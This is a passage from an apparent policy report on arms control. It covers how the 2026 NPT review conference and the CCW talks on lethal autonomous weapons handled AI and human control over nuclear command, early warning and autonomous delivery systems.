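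Rev. 2 also dropped the examples of risks, according to the later part of *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. These included entanglement and interference with command systems, the paragraph's only link to the conventional and cyber threats that can endanger nuclear forces from outside. The paragraph's supporters secured a stronger adjective and a mention of the technology by name, but the paragraph lost much of what states would have been asked to discuss.

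By Rev. 3, Viet had cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and the only relevant text Elbahtimy still found was a general reference to emerging technologies in a list of possible topics for talks. The United Nations account confirms that Rev. 4 did not contain the initial draft's wording on human control.

The text on other risk-reduction measures also became weaker. Rev. 2 had called for the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war. Its suggestions included lower alert levels and, according to the comparison, procedures to give leaders more time to decide. Extra time would help a leader catch a mistaken assessment, whether it came from a neural network or a training tape. Rev. 3 called only for the five to "explore voluntary measures".

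### Russia's reported opposition

InDepthNews, an online news outlet, reported that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. This is plausible because in December 2024 Russia had objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. Rev. 1 and Rev. 2 contained very similar terms.

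But the conference monitoring does not confirm it. The Arms Control Association's reports from the second and third weeks name the United States as a critic of the text on nuclear testing, China of the text on multilateral arms control, and France and Russia of calls for urgency on disarmament. They name no critic of the text on AI. Elbahtimy wrote that the removal would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", referring to more than one state but naming none.

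The decisive days were also the hardest to observe, because the plenary meetings had by then closed to outsiders. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that delegates spent two of those days without finishing even the preamble of Rev. 2. Viet may have dropped the paragraph to satisfy Russia or several governments, or partly because a shorter document had a better chance of being adopted.

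Russia did apparently get its way on other points. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the deletion of two paragraphs in the last round to Russian objections. One was about North Korea's nuclear weapons and the other was about safety at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The paper also describes the five nuclear-weapon states working together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the document, so the other four may not have been defending the AI paragraph.

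If Russia was the only objector and disliked undefined terms, the parties could try again with plainer wording, perhaps borrowed from Russia's own national report. If several of the five nuclear-weapon states preferred not to say anything jointly, better drafting would not help much.

### The failure over Iran

The conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document for a different reason. The last draft contained a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and also objected because Viet had removed an earlier passage about attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel had carried out those attacks, the latest only weeks before the conference.

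Viet concluded there was no consensus and never submitted the document for adoption. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept Rev. 4 and blamed Iran for holding the other parties "hostage". Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference. The dispute did not concern AI, and the AI paragraph had been removed at least a day earlier. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute that afternoon, the parties would have adopted a final document with no mention of human control.

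The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Sethi and Samudra (2026) argue in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that people were too quick to blame the latest failure on the single paragraph about Iran, and Viet spoke of difficulties with more than one section. In June he said the outcome was "disappointing, but it was not surprising" (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

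The parties negotiate the final document as a single package, so no part is agreed until all of it is. Even if Viet had kept a strong AI paragraph to the end, it would have failed with the rest of the document over the sentence on Iran. A government that wants a rule on AI has to wait for a review conference at which disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and nuclear testing are all mild enough for every party to accept the text.

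The United States tried to save one part of the package by proposing to adopt seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and China's delegate argued that it was not feasible to pick out one part of a package.

Those paragraphs could have been useful for governing military AI. In the version that Elbahtimy describes, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have faced a session on its national report at future review conferences, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions from other parties in advance. A non-nuclear state could then have asked the United States what counts as "informing" a decision, or asked Russia what a "decisive role" for humans rules out. Either government could have refused to answer, but the other parties would have seen it refuse.

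### The objection that risk reduction makes nuclear weapons look normal

Some non-nuclear states and disarmament groups distrust risk reduction, the diplomatic term for measures that make nuclear war less likely while the weapons remain. Such measures include hotlines, lower alert levels and human control. They worry that governments that spend their time discussing how the five nuclear-weapon states should manage their arsenals will come to accept that the five will keep them.

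The 2022 working paper, *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, is open to this complaint because it presents its sponsors as careful owners of weapons that they have promised to eliminate. In Rev. 1 and Rev. 2, according to the anonymous comparison, the whole conference would have "welcomed" statements by the nuclear-weapon states on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The conference includes countries that have waited for disarmament since 1970.

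*NPT News in Review* (2026), a record of the conference by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that most states in the opening debate rejected the idea that nuclear weapons make anyone safer. Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons argued that deterrence carries risks, possibly existential ones. If they are right, a launch by a calm, well-informed person is as much of a danger as a launch by faulty software, and a pledge on human control addresses only the software risk.

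The reply is that disarmament will take decades at best, while a false alarm could come this year. People in non-nuclear countries would also suffer in a war it caused, so they have their own reasons to want to reduce the risk. Many of their governments evidently agree. Switzerland led a group of middle powers that wanted much firmer language on risk reduction, and pressure from states at the conference got AI named in the text.

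Viet's drafts tried to satisfy both sides. The paragraph on human control began "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and another warned that risk reduction cannot substitute for elimination. But such a warning is easy to include, and the changes to the rest of the document give the objectors some support. The United Nations account lists many disarmament passages that Viet removed or weakened, and finds greater emphasis on dialogue, transparency and risk reduction in the last draft. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states for forcing out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

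Risk reduction did take up some of the space that disarmament had occupied. But giving up on language about human control would not have restored the disarmament passages, since the last draft had neither. The objection is strongest when the five nuclear-weapon states offer a pledge on AI as their contribution under Article VI. It is much weaker when the pledge accompanies limits on the weapons themselves, or when non-nuclear states demand it.

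### The review process against the six tests

The NPT's main attraction is its membership, which, unlike that of the P5 process, includes states without nuclear weapons whose drones or cyber operations could threaten a nuclear command system. A serious gap is that the other four nuclear-armed states belong to neither forum, and the treaty has no place for them as nuclear powers. The United Nations summary of 2024 records the call for states outside the treaty to join "as non-nuclear-weapon States", which would mean giving up their arsenals first, and none of the four will do that for the sake of a rule on software.

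The mandate of the NPT review process is wide enough to cover military AI near nuclear weapons. The early drafts of 2026 dealt with entangled conventional forces and interference with command systems as well as human control, and the conference reports record no objection that such subjects were out of order.

Consensus is harder to reach in the NPT review process than among the five nuclear-weapon states, and a state can block it over issues unrelated to AI, as Iran and the United States showed. The General Assembly needed only a majority vote to pass resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command. An NPT text would carry more weight with the five because they would have accepted it, but they have not yet accepted one.

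About 130 states took part in 2026, far too many for a confidential exchange. Closing the plenary in the last week kept out journalists and campaigners, but rival governments were still in the room. The P5, or some other small group, would have to work out elsewhere what "critical" or "informing" means in practice, and could then bring the result to the NPT.

To check compliance, the IAEA inspects nuclear material in non-nuclear states, but it has no authority over the command systems of the five nuclear-weapon states and no expertise in them. NPT members customarily submit national reports, which each government writes itself.

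The process is also slow. The next preparatory sessions are in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the next review conference is in 2031 (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The parties therefore cannot adopt a final document on AI before then. The five nuclear-weapon states could report sooner. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs would have had them report on their disarmament efforts to the 2028 session. Any party can still ask them to explain in their reports how they keep humans in control, and whether that covers early warning. Asking does not require consensus, but nothing obliges the five to answer.

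## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: its mandate and the decision of November 2026

India, Israel and Pakistan are outside both the P5 process and the NPT, but they belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as do the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. Governments have also used the CCW since 2014 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A state that wants a rule on AI and nuclear weapons would find nearly all the relevant governments there, already experienced with a related subject, but the convention is about conventional arms.

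### A convention that grows by protocol

States adopted the CCW in 1980. Its own articles are mostly procedural, and the limits on weapons are in separate protocols, each on one type of weapon. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts.

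The laser protocol of 1995 is an obvious model for LAWS, because governments agreed on it before any army had used such a weapon in war. According to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had accepted the laser protocol by May 2026. The other 17 attend the same meetings but are not bound by the ban. A protocol on autonomous weapons would work the same way, so the United States or Russia could let the others adopt one, decline to join it, and remain in the CCW.

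They could also block its adoption, because the parties decide by consensus, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that the parties then set up. Every party may attend the group, and despite its name, most speakers are diplomats.

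### Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states

The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the November 2025 annual meeting lists China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the parties that took part. It does not list North Korea as a party, signatory or observer.

The convention treats recognised nuclear powers the same as its other members. India can therefore accept a protocol without accepting a lower rank than China, and Israel can discuss autonomous weapons without admitting that it has nuclear ones, neither of which is possible in the NPT. Ukraine and Russia both attended the 2025 meeting, which matters because Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars. Of the forums examined so far, the CCW comes closest to including every government whose weapons or drones could set off a nuclear crisis.

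North Korea's absence would still give the United States a reason to refuse some limits, such as one on tracking mobile launchers. But the CCW lacks only one of the nine nuclear-armed states, a small gap compared with those in the P5 process and the NPT, and its subject matter is a much larger obstacle than its membership.

### Whether the mandate reaches nuclear weapons

The GGE worked from 2024 to 2026 under a mandate the parties agreed in 2023. Its task, "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a later text, on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The parties told the group not to prejudge the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be a treaty or a voluntary document.

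These words do not expressly exclude nuclear weapons. A delegation could argue that an autonomous submarine with a nuclear torpedo falls "in the area of" LAWS because it is lethal and autonomous, whatever it carries. But the opening phrase refers to the convention, whose full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Article 8, which sets out how parties add protocols, also refers to "other categories of conventional weapons". The convention does not define "conventional", but few lawyers would read the word as covering a nuclear warhead.

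The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December 2025, does not mention nuclear weapons. It opens with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" in square brackets, which mark wording that has not yet been agreed. After the group adopted the final elements on 4 September 2026, its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that they characterise LAWS "within the framework of the CCW", according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Six nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) spoke about the elements at that meeting, and none brought up nuclear weapons.

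One passage of the December draft could support a wider reading. It applies international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". A non-nuclear state could point out that this phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. However, the passage only restates existing law, so it would not create a new rule about AI in a nuclear force.

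The nuclear-armed states have insisted on this distinction before. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, it declared that the protocol's new rules applied only to conventional weapons. In the CCW, such a state could block a proposal by withholding consensus, without having to win the legal argument.

### The definition adopted in September 2026

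The group had never before agreed on what a LAWS is. The wording is in paragraph 25 of its report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces and analyses. It has four parts:

- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
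- It must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

States call this a "characterization" because some of them did not want a legal definition. According to 日本時事新聞, the characterization excludes a system if the people who plan or carry out the attack decide both the specific target and the timing.

Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read some agreed understandings into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under these understandings, whether a system counts as a LAWS depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" means one that people have picked out, such as a particular military formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system selects which objects to attack, it is a LAWS.

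The first part of the definition is looser than in earlier drafts, which required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated" rather than "operating together". The chair said that the new wording meant the same, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions this. A missile is functionally integrated with the launcher it needs to fly, but not with a distant sensor that happens to pass it useful data. That sensor might well still be "operating together" with the missile. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the weapon that hits it can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the "system" in advance.

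### An autonomous vehicle with a nuclear weapon

Russia's alleged Poseidon is an underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. The warhead puts it outside the convention's scope, though it is the clearest example of a machine that seems to belong in the LAWS talks. Even if all the parties agreed to ignore the warhead, Poseidon might not meet the definition of LAWS. If officers choose the target port and the time of attack, the vehicle navigates there on its own, even over days, but does not choose what to destroy.

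A vehicle that waited at sea for weeks and attacked when its own software detected a nuclear war would meet the definition, because no person would have decided when to attack. The definition would therefore cover the most alarming design but not the one a navy is more likely to build, which is also dangerous because its owner may be unable to recall it.

Vehicles that can carry either type of warhead are harder to deal with. An autonomous bomber that can choose its own targets is a LAWS when it carries conventional bombs, so any CCW rules on testing, legal review and human control would apply to its software. Loading a nuclear bomb takes it outside the convention's scope, but the software is probably the same. CCW rules could therefore indirectly influence some nuclear missions. That possibility also gives owners of such aircraft a reason to ask for an exemption, and the December draft allowed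 for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

### AI in early warning

An early-warning network detects and reports but does not attack anything. If a leader then decides how to respond, a human has intervened between the detection and the attack, so the whole chain falls outside the definition.

This is true even of Lin's hypothetical chain, in which the president is the only human. Only a fully automatic retaliation system would qualify, and the convention would not cover it anyway because its warheads are nuclear.

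A second problem is that the CCW applies in armed conflict, but warning centres operate every day and most of their false alarms will come in peacetime. The Soviet Union and the United States were not at war during Petrov's false alarm.

The loose wording about components does bring a small part of early warning back into scope. A radar that warns of ballistic missiles might also pass data to an air-defence battery that fires automatically. Under the reading in EJIL: Talk!, the radar could then count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can feed data to one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, and they might have to include the radar in that check. But the lawyers would be asking whether the battery can distinguish an airliner from a bomber, and would have no reason to ask whether the radar's error rate is low enough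 for a nuclear decision.

### A conventional weapon that hunts missile launchers

The convention does apply to a drone with an ordinary explosive charge, which is a conventional weapon. If an officer sends the drone to search a forest and destroy any mobile launcher it finds, the drone is selecting from a class of targets, which makes it a LAWS under the chair's understanding. The launcher's crew would probably die, but the definition depends on capability, so the drone would count even if the launcher were empty.

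The exclusion applies if an analyst finds a particular launcher on a satellite image and an officer orders a missile to hit it at noon, however much AI helped with the search. It probably also covers the strikes that have already come close to nuclear forces. People presumably selected both the air base at which India fired its BrahMos missiles in May 2025 and the Russian radars that Ukraine attacked.

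The larger difficulty is that the CCW exists to protect civilians, and to protect soldiers from needless suffering. A missile launcher in a forest is a military target with few civilians nearby. The December draft would have limited LAWS to a defined area and to military objects, and a launcher-hunting drone can easily meet both conditions. By the standards of humanitarian law, it is close to a model weapon. It is dangerous because the owner of the launchers may fear losing them and fire first, and the elements do not address that danger.

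The parties could change this in a protocol. The elements already ask states to limit the types of targets that a LAWS may attack, and a protocol could bar autonomous weapons from selecting nuclear launchers and command posts as targets. But many launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional missiles, so a weapon would have to recognise which launchers held nuclear missiles, and armed forces would resist a rule that protected every launcher that might carry one.

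### How the elements took shape

The final elements are weaker than the December draft in some places. That draft said states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that they could not use lawfully. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed what remained of this paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, he did so because some delegations thought that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

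The deletion also matters for nuclear arms control, most of which limits what states may build and deploy. Without that paragraph, the elements mainly cover how states use weapons and how they should prepare to use them lawfully. A ban on building autonomous nuclear vehicles would have been easier to attach to a text that already covered manufacture.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, had asked for two further prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports the ICRC's view that the group had only confirmed general principles of law and had not agreed on what to prohibit. Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to narrow the definition.

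Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the group's progress. Türkiye accepted the report but stated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

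### Positions before the review conference

The parties review the convention roughly every five years. The seventh review conference, in November 2026, had to decide what the GGE would do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

Support for negotiations had grown. According to Reaching Critical Will, Brazil declared in September 2025, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The working paper that followed also listed Peru and two nuclear-armed states, France and Pakistan, as supporters. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 supporting states, 66 of them CCW parties.

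Halfway through the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test than readiness to negotiate on a particular text. The rise from 70 to 98 may therefore be partly due to a change in what the campaign counted.

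The September preparatory meeting showed how far apart the main governments were:

- Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that would handle LAWS at the conference. Peru had joined the 2025 call for negotiations, but a chair has to look for words that everyone can accept, and at this meeting the ambassador did not argue for either side.
- The European states were divided. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and said that more discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said that the mandate "could be" one for negotiations, then offered to accept whatever could win consensus. The United Kingdom asked for "broad support" and did not call for a treaty.
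- The United States praised the elements and asked for several more years of detailed legal and technical work.
- Russia called the CCW "the best possible platform" and wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. It saw no case for new restrictions, and thought each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

Nearly every speaker, including Russia, praised the CCW, though not necessarily for the same reasons. States that want strong rules value the CCW because the major military powers are in it, but states that don't want such rules also have a reason to prefer it, since they can block them there.

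### Russia's procedural objections

The CCW had had procedural problems for some time. In September 2025 three regional groups told the secretariat that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting of the parties. A Ugandan ambassador eventually agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day and have no general debate.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under a Swiss president, Ambassador Thöni. On the first day Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted it. 日本時事新聞, citing the final document, reports that they also failed to agree on rules of procedure or on the opening part of a final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working.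 The document does not record who objected.

Most of the usual business of a review conference failed in Geneva, but the parties still reached a decision on LAWS, the one that most delegations had come for. At the NPT conference six months earlier, by contrast, a dispute over Iran had blocked the entire final document. The Geneva outcome suggests that CCW parties can agree on one subject even when the rest of the meeting fails, provided that no state objects to the subject itself.

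### The new mandate

Four versions of the GGE's next task were on the table at one time or another. The details are from 日本時事新聞.

| Version | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
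| A proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The seven states replied that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements as they went along, without another round of discussion first.

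The decision came on Saturday 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end. The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument by consensus. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

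The deadline falls about midway between the dates that the seven states and the United States wanted. The United States also got its ten days a year and avoided any commitment to a treaty. For nuclear weapons, the new instrument's subject matters more than these terms. The parties tied the instrument to humanitarian law even more explicitly than they had tied the elements in 2023, so a government that wanted to bring in early warning or strategic stability would have a weaker basis for doing so than before.

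### Two readings of the result

The Swiss presidency called the decision a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. This view has some merit. The 2023 mandate required the GGE only to draft elements of an instrument. The conference endorsed those elements, and the GGE must now write the instrument itself and say by a set date whether it should be binding. The parties are also paying for an extra staff member.

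Jurist reports that the ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC saw a strong signal, however, in the large majority that had spoken for negotiations. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Associated Press that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". The Associated Press reports that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia but also accused the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, left open whether the outcome should be seen as positive or negative.

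The Swiss are right that the parties have shifted their positions on the text. But the GGE must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, including its recommendation on legal form, so the states that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to block a protocol in the same way. They may have less excuse to do so, because they will have helped to write the finished text, but nothing in their statements suggests that this will persuade them to accept a protocol.

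Supporters of a treaty have one other option inside the convention: Article 8, which allows a majority of the parties to have a conference called to consider an additional protocol. Panama suggested exploring it, and Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had also raised it in a joint paper. This route would avoid a veto on starting negotiations, but the conference would still need a text that the states attending could accept, and the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus. Article 8 could not be used for a nuclear protocol, since it covers only conventional weapons.

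### The CCW against the six tests

The CCW does better on membership than the other two forums, although belonging to the convention does not commit a state to any new protocol. Its mandate is the worst fit of the three. The P5 can discuss any nuclear matter they like, and the 2026 drafts at the NPT conference covered both human control and entangled conventional forces. In the CCW, a delegation proposing a rule on nuclear command would first need every other delegation to agree that the subject belonged there.

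States might refuse a nuclear item for reasons other than protecting nuclear arsenals. Austria or Brazil could fear that it would give opponents of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems another excuse for delay. India told the preparatory meeting that parallel mandates and parallel sets of rules "must be avoided", and a nuclear chapter in the CCW would overlap with other bodies' work.

The CCW's consensus rule is as strict as the one in the NPT review process, but its record is a little better, since the parties have now agreed on both a definition of LAWS and a new mandate within three months. They did so partly by avoiding the question of whether anything would be binding.

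The GGE is a poor place to discuss secrets, because the UN broadcasts its formal meetings, campaign groups may attend, and anyone can read the transcripts. In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, took the hardest paragraphs, on the role of humans, into an informal evening session. That helps delegates negotiate wording, but they could hardly discuss which parts of a warning system worry them in a room with 128 governments.

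The CCW's main advantage is that it is the only one of the three forums with a workable route to binding law on conventional autonomous weapons near nuclear forces, if its members choose to use it. A CCW protocol is a treaty, and it enters into force once twenty states have accepted it. NPT final documents and P5 statements are only political commitments, and amending the NPT is close to impossible.

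Compliance would depend mostly on trust because the convention has no inspectors. In September the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to LAWS, and India wanted a place to discuss how governments put the elements into practice. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. Governments that will not show one another the software of a battlefield drone are even less likely to share that of a nuclear warning centre.

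The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. A state worried about drones that hunt missile launchers could propose there that nuclear forces be among the targets an autonomous weapon may not select on its own. Because the proposal would limit a conventional weapon, the state would not have to mention anyone's nuclear command system or reopen the convention's scope.

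## What the autonomous weapons debate can lend to nuclear rules

A government could copy a rule on autonomous weapons from the CCW talks into a P5 statement or an NPT document, where the CCW's restriction to conventional weapons would not apply. Diplomats have spent more than a decade working out how people should control machines that use force, and the nuclear-armed states have published nothing comparable about their own command systems. The two main ideas to borrow are the two-tier approach and a standard called "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

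### The two-tier approach

The two-tier approach bans some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for using the rest. Secretary-General Guterres used the same division when he asked the November review conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

The first tier in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS consists of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, either because they are inherently indiscriminate or because their users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Armed forces may use other LAWS, but they should limit what these weapons target and where and how long they operate, and be able to switch them off.

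Most of the disagreement is about how much belongs in the first tier. The ICRC would add weapons that target people. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States want no new binding rules.

Human control has moved from the tier of prohibitions to the tier of regulations. Digital Watch describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited the use of LAWS without context-appropriate human control. The December 2025 draft says only that such control "is needed" and lists ways in which states "should" ensure it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 one delegation asked for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful control. Such a ban would settle the matter when engineers design the weapon, instead of leaving each armed force to judge whether it had enough control each time it used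 one.

### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

States have never defined this phrase precisely, but its basic idea is that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A warship's crew, for example, may switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The crew has no time to approve each shot, but it decides when to turn the gun on and can see that there are no airliners nearby.

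The GGE's chair asked delegations whether the phrase allows this kind of indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye's delegate gave the country's own answer when the group finished in September 2026, saying that control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which suggests a minimum that applies everywhere.

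### Both ideas applied to early warning

Suppose a state's early-warning software combines satellite and radar data, discards the tracks it classifies as harmless, and gives officers an assessment with a confidence figure. How would the LAWS rules apply to it?

The first tier bans weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate. Warning software doesn't attack anything, so the nearest equivalent would be a ban on software with an unknown error rate. Operators can measure part of that rate, because satellites detect many space launches and missile tests every year. But they have almost no data from a real crisis, in which an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. A strict ban would therefore remove all machine learning from early warning, and perhaps some older software too, while a loose one would remove nothing.

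The only clear candidate for the first tier is a link that turns a warning into a launch order without a person in between. Four of the P5 have already ruled that out in their pledges on human control.

The second tier is more useful. The table takes conditions from the December 2025 draft and looks for an equivalent in a warning centre.

| Condition for LAWS | Equivalent in early warning | Would it help? |
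|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command | A named officer answers for each assessment | A little; warning centres already have a chain of command |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | None, because the network has to watch everywhere all the time | No |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | Nobody retrains the model or moves the alarm threshold without an officer's approval | Yes |
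| A way to deactivate the system in time | Operators can remove the AI and work from the sensor data | Yes, if they practise it |
| Realistic testing, training, and measures against automation bias | Drills in which the software is confidently wrong | Yes |

The lack of an equivalent in the second row is a serious loss. A commander who cannot supervise a drone can still check what is in a small area and keep the drone there for an hour, but nobody can confine a warning network that way. The closest substitute would be to limit what the software may do with the data. For instance, it might be allowed to rank tracks for an officer's attention but never to delete them.

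Deactivation is also riskier for nuclear warning systems. A switched-off drone is harmless, but a leader whose warning system shuts down during a crisis may suspect an attack. A nuclear rule would have to specify what the operators use instead.

Another condition in the GGE's July 2026 draft could help. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as a requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If early-warning software were traceable, an officer who had enough time could follow an alarm back to the tracks behind it and might notice, as Petrov did, that five missiles would be an oddly small first strike.

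### Where the transfer fails

The LAWS debate focuses on two "critical functions" of a weapon, selecting a target and attacking it. According to Su and colleagues, the ICRC asked in 2015 that people keep significant control over both.

In a nuclear force, people already perform both functions. Su and colleagues describe how US Strategic Command and other American commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets in advance, when there is time to argue about them. The president alone decides on launch. Judging whether an attack is under way is a separate function, and it is the dangerous one. LAWS rules barely address it because a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon usually knows that a war has begun.

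Suppose a warning system mistakes something for a missile attack and reports 97 per cent confidence. The officers, who have seen the software get it right for years, pass the report on. The president has six minutes, asks whether anyone disagrees, hears nothing and approves a retaliatory strike from a plan that people wrote. Because people chose every target and ordered the attack, the strike would fully comply with a rule about engaging targets.

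One part of the LAWS debate is more relevant to the problem. A 2024 UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, found that states want the people in charge to have "sufficient information" about the weapon and the situation. For nuclear use, that could mean the second source of information that the experts in Geneva proposed in 2024. The president in the example had only one source, even if many sensors fed it.

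The phrase "context-appropriate" is the part least worth borrowing. In conventional war, it lets commanders accept less direct control when time is short, as with the ship's gun, where a mistake would usually just waste some ammunition. A government that plans to launch on warning could argue in the same way that a few minutes leave no time to doubt the computer. A nuclear rule therefore needs a minimum level of human control that stays the same however little time is available. American policy already makes this distinction on paper, since the 2022 nuclear review promised a human in the loop "in all cases".

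Another problem is that the LAWS rules rest on the law of targeting, which protects civilians and so gives little basis for prohibiting a drone that hunts missile launchers. The ICRC even wants to restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles and military radars, because a radar is much less likely than a bus to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes.

But some of those missiles carry nuclear warheads, and some of those radars warn of nuclear attack. If states also banned autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants, much of the remaining lawful use of autonomous weapons would be against equipment that a nuclear-armed state may fear losing.

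Some governments would also object to a second tier for nuclear weapons, because it would list the conditions under which a nuclear system is acceptable. Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons put all such weapons in the first tier.

### A ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems

The two-tier approach works much better for the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, because a state can ban a type of vehicle without deciding how much a president should trust a computer.

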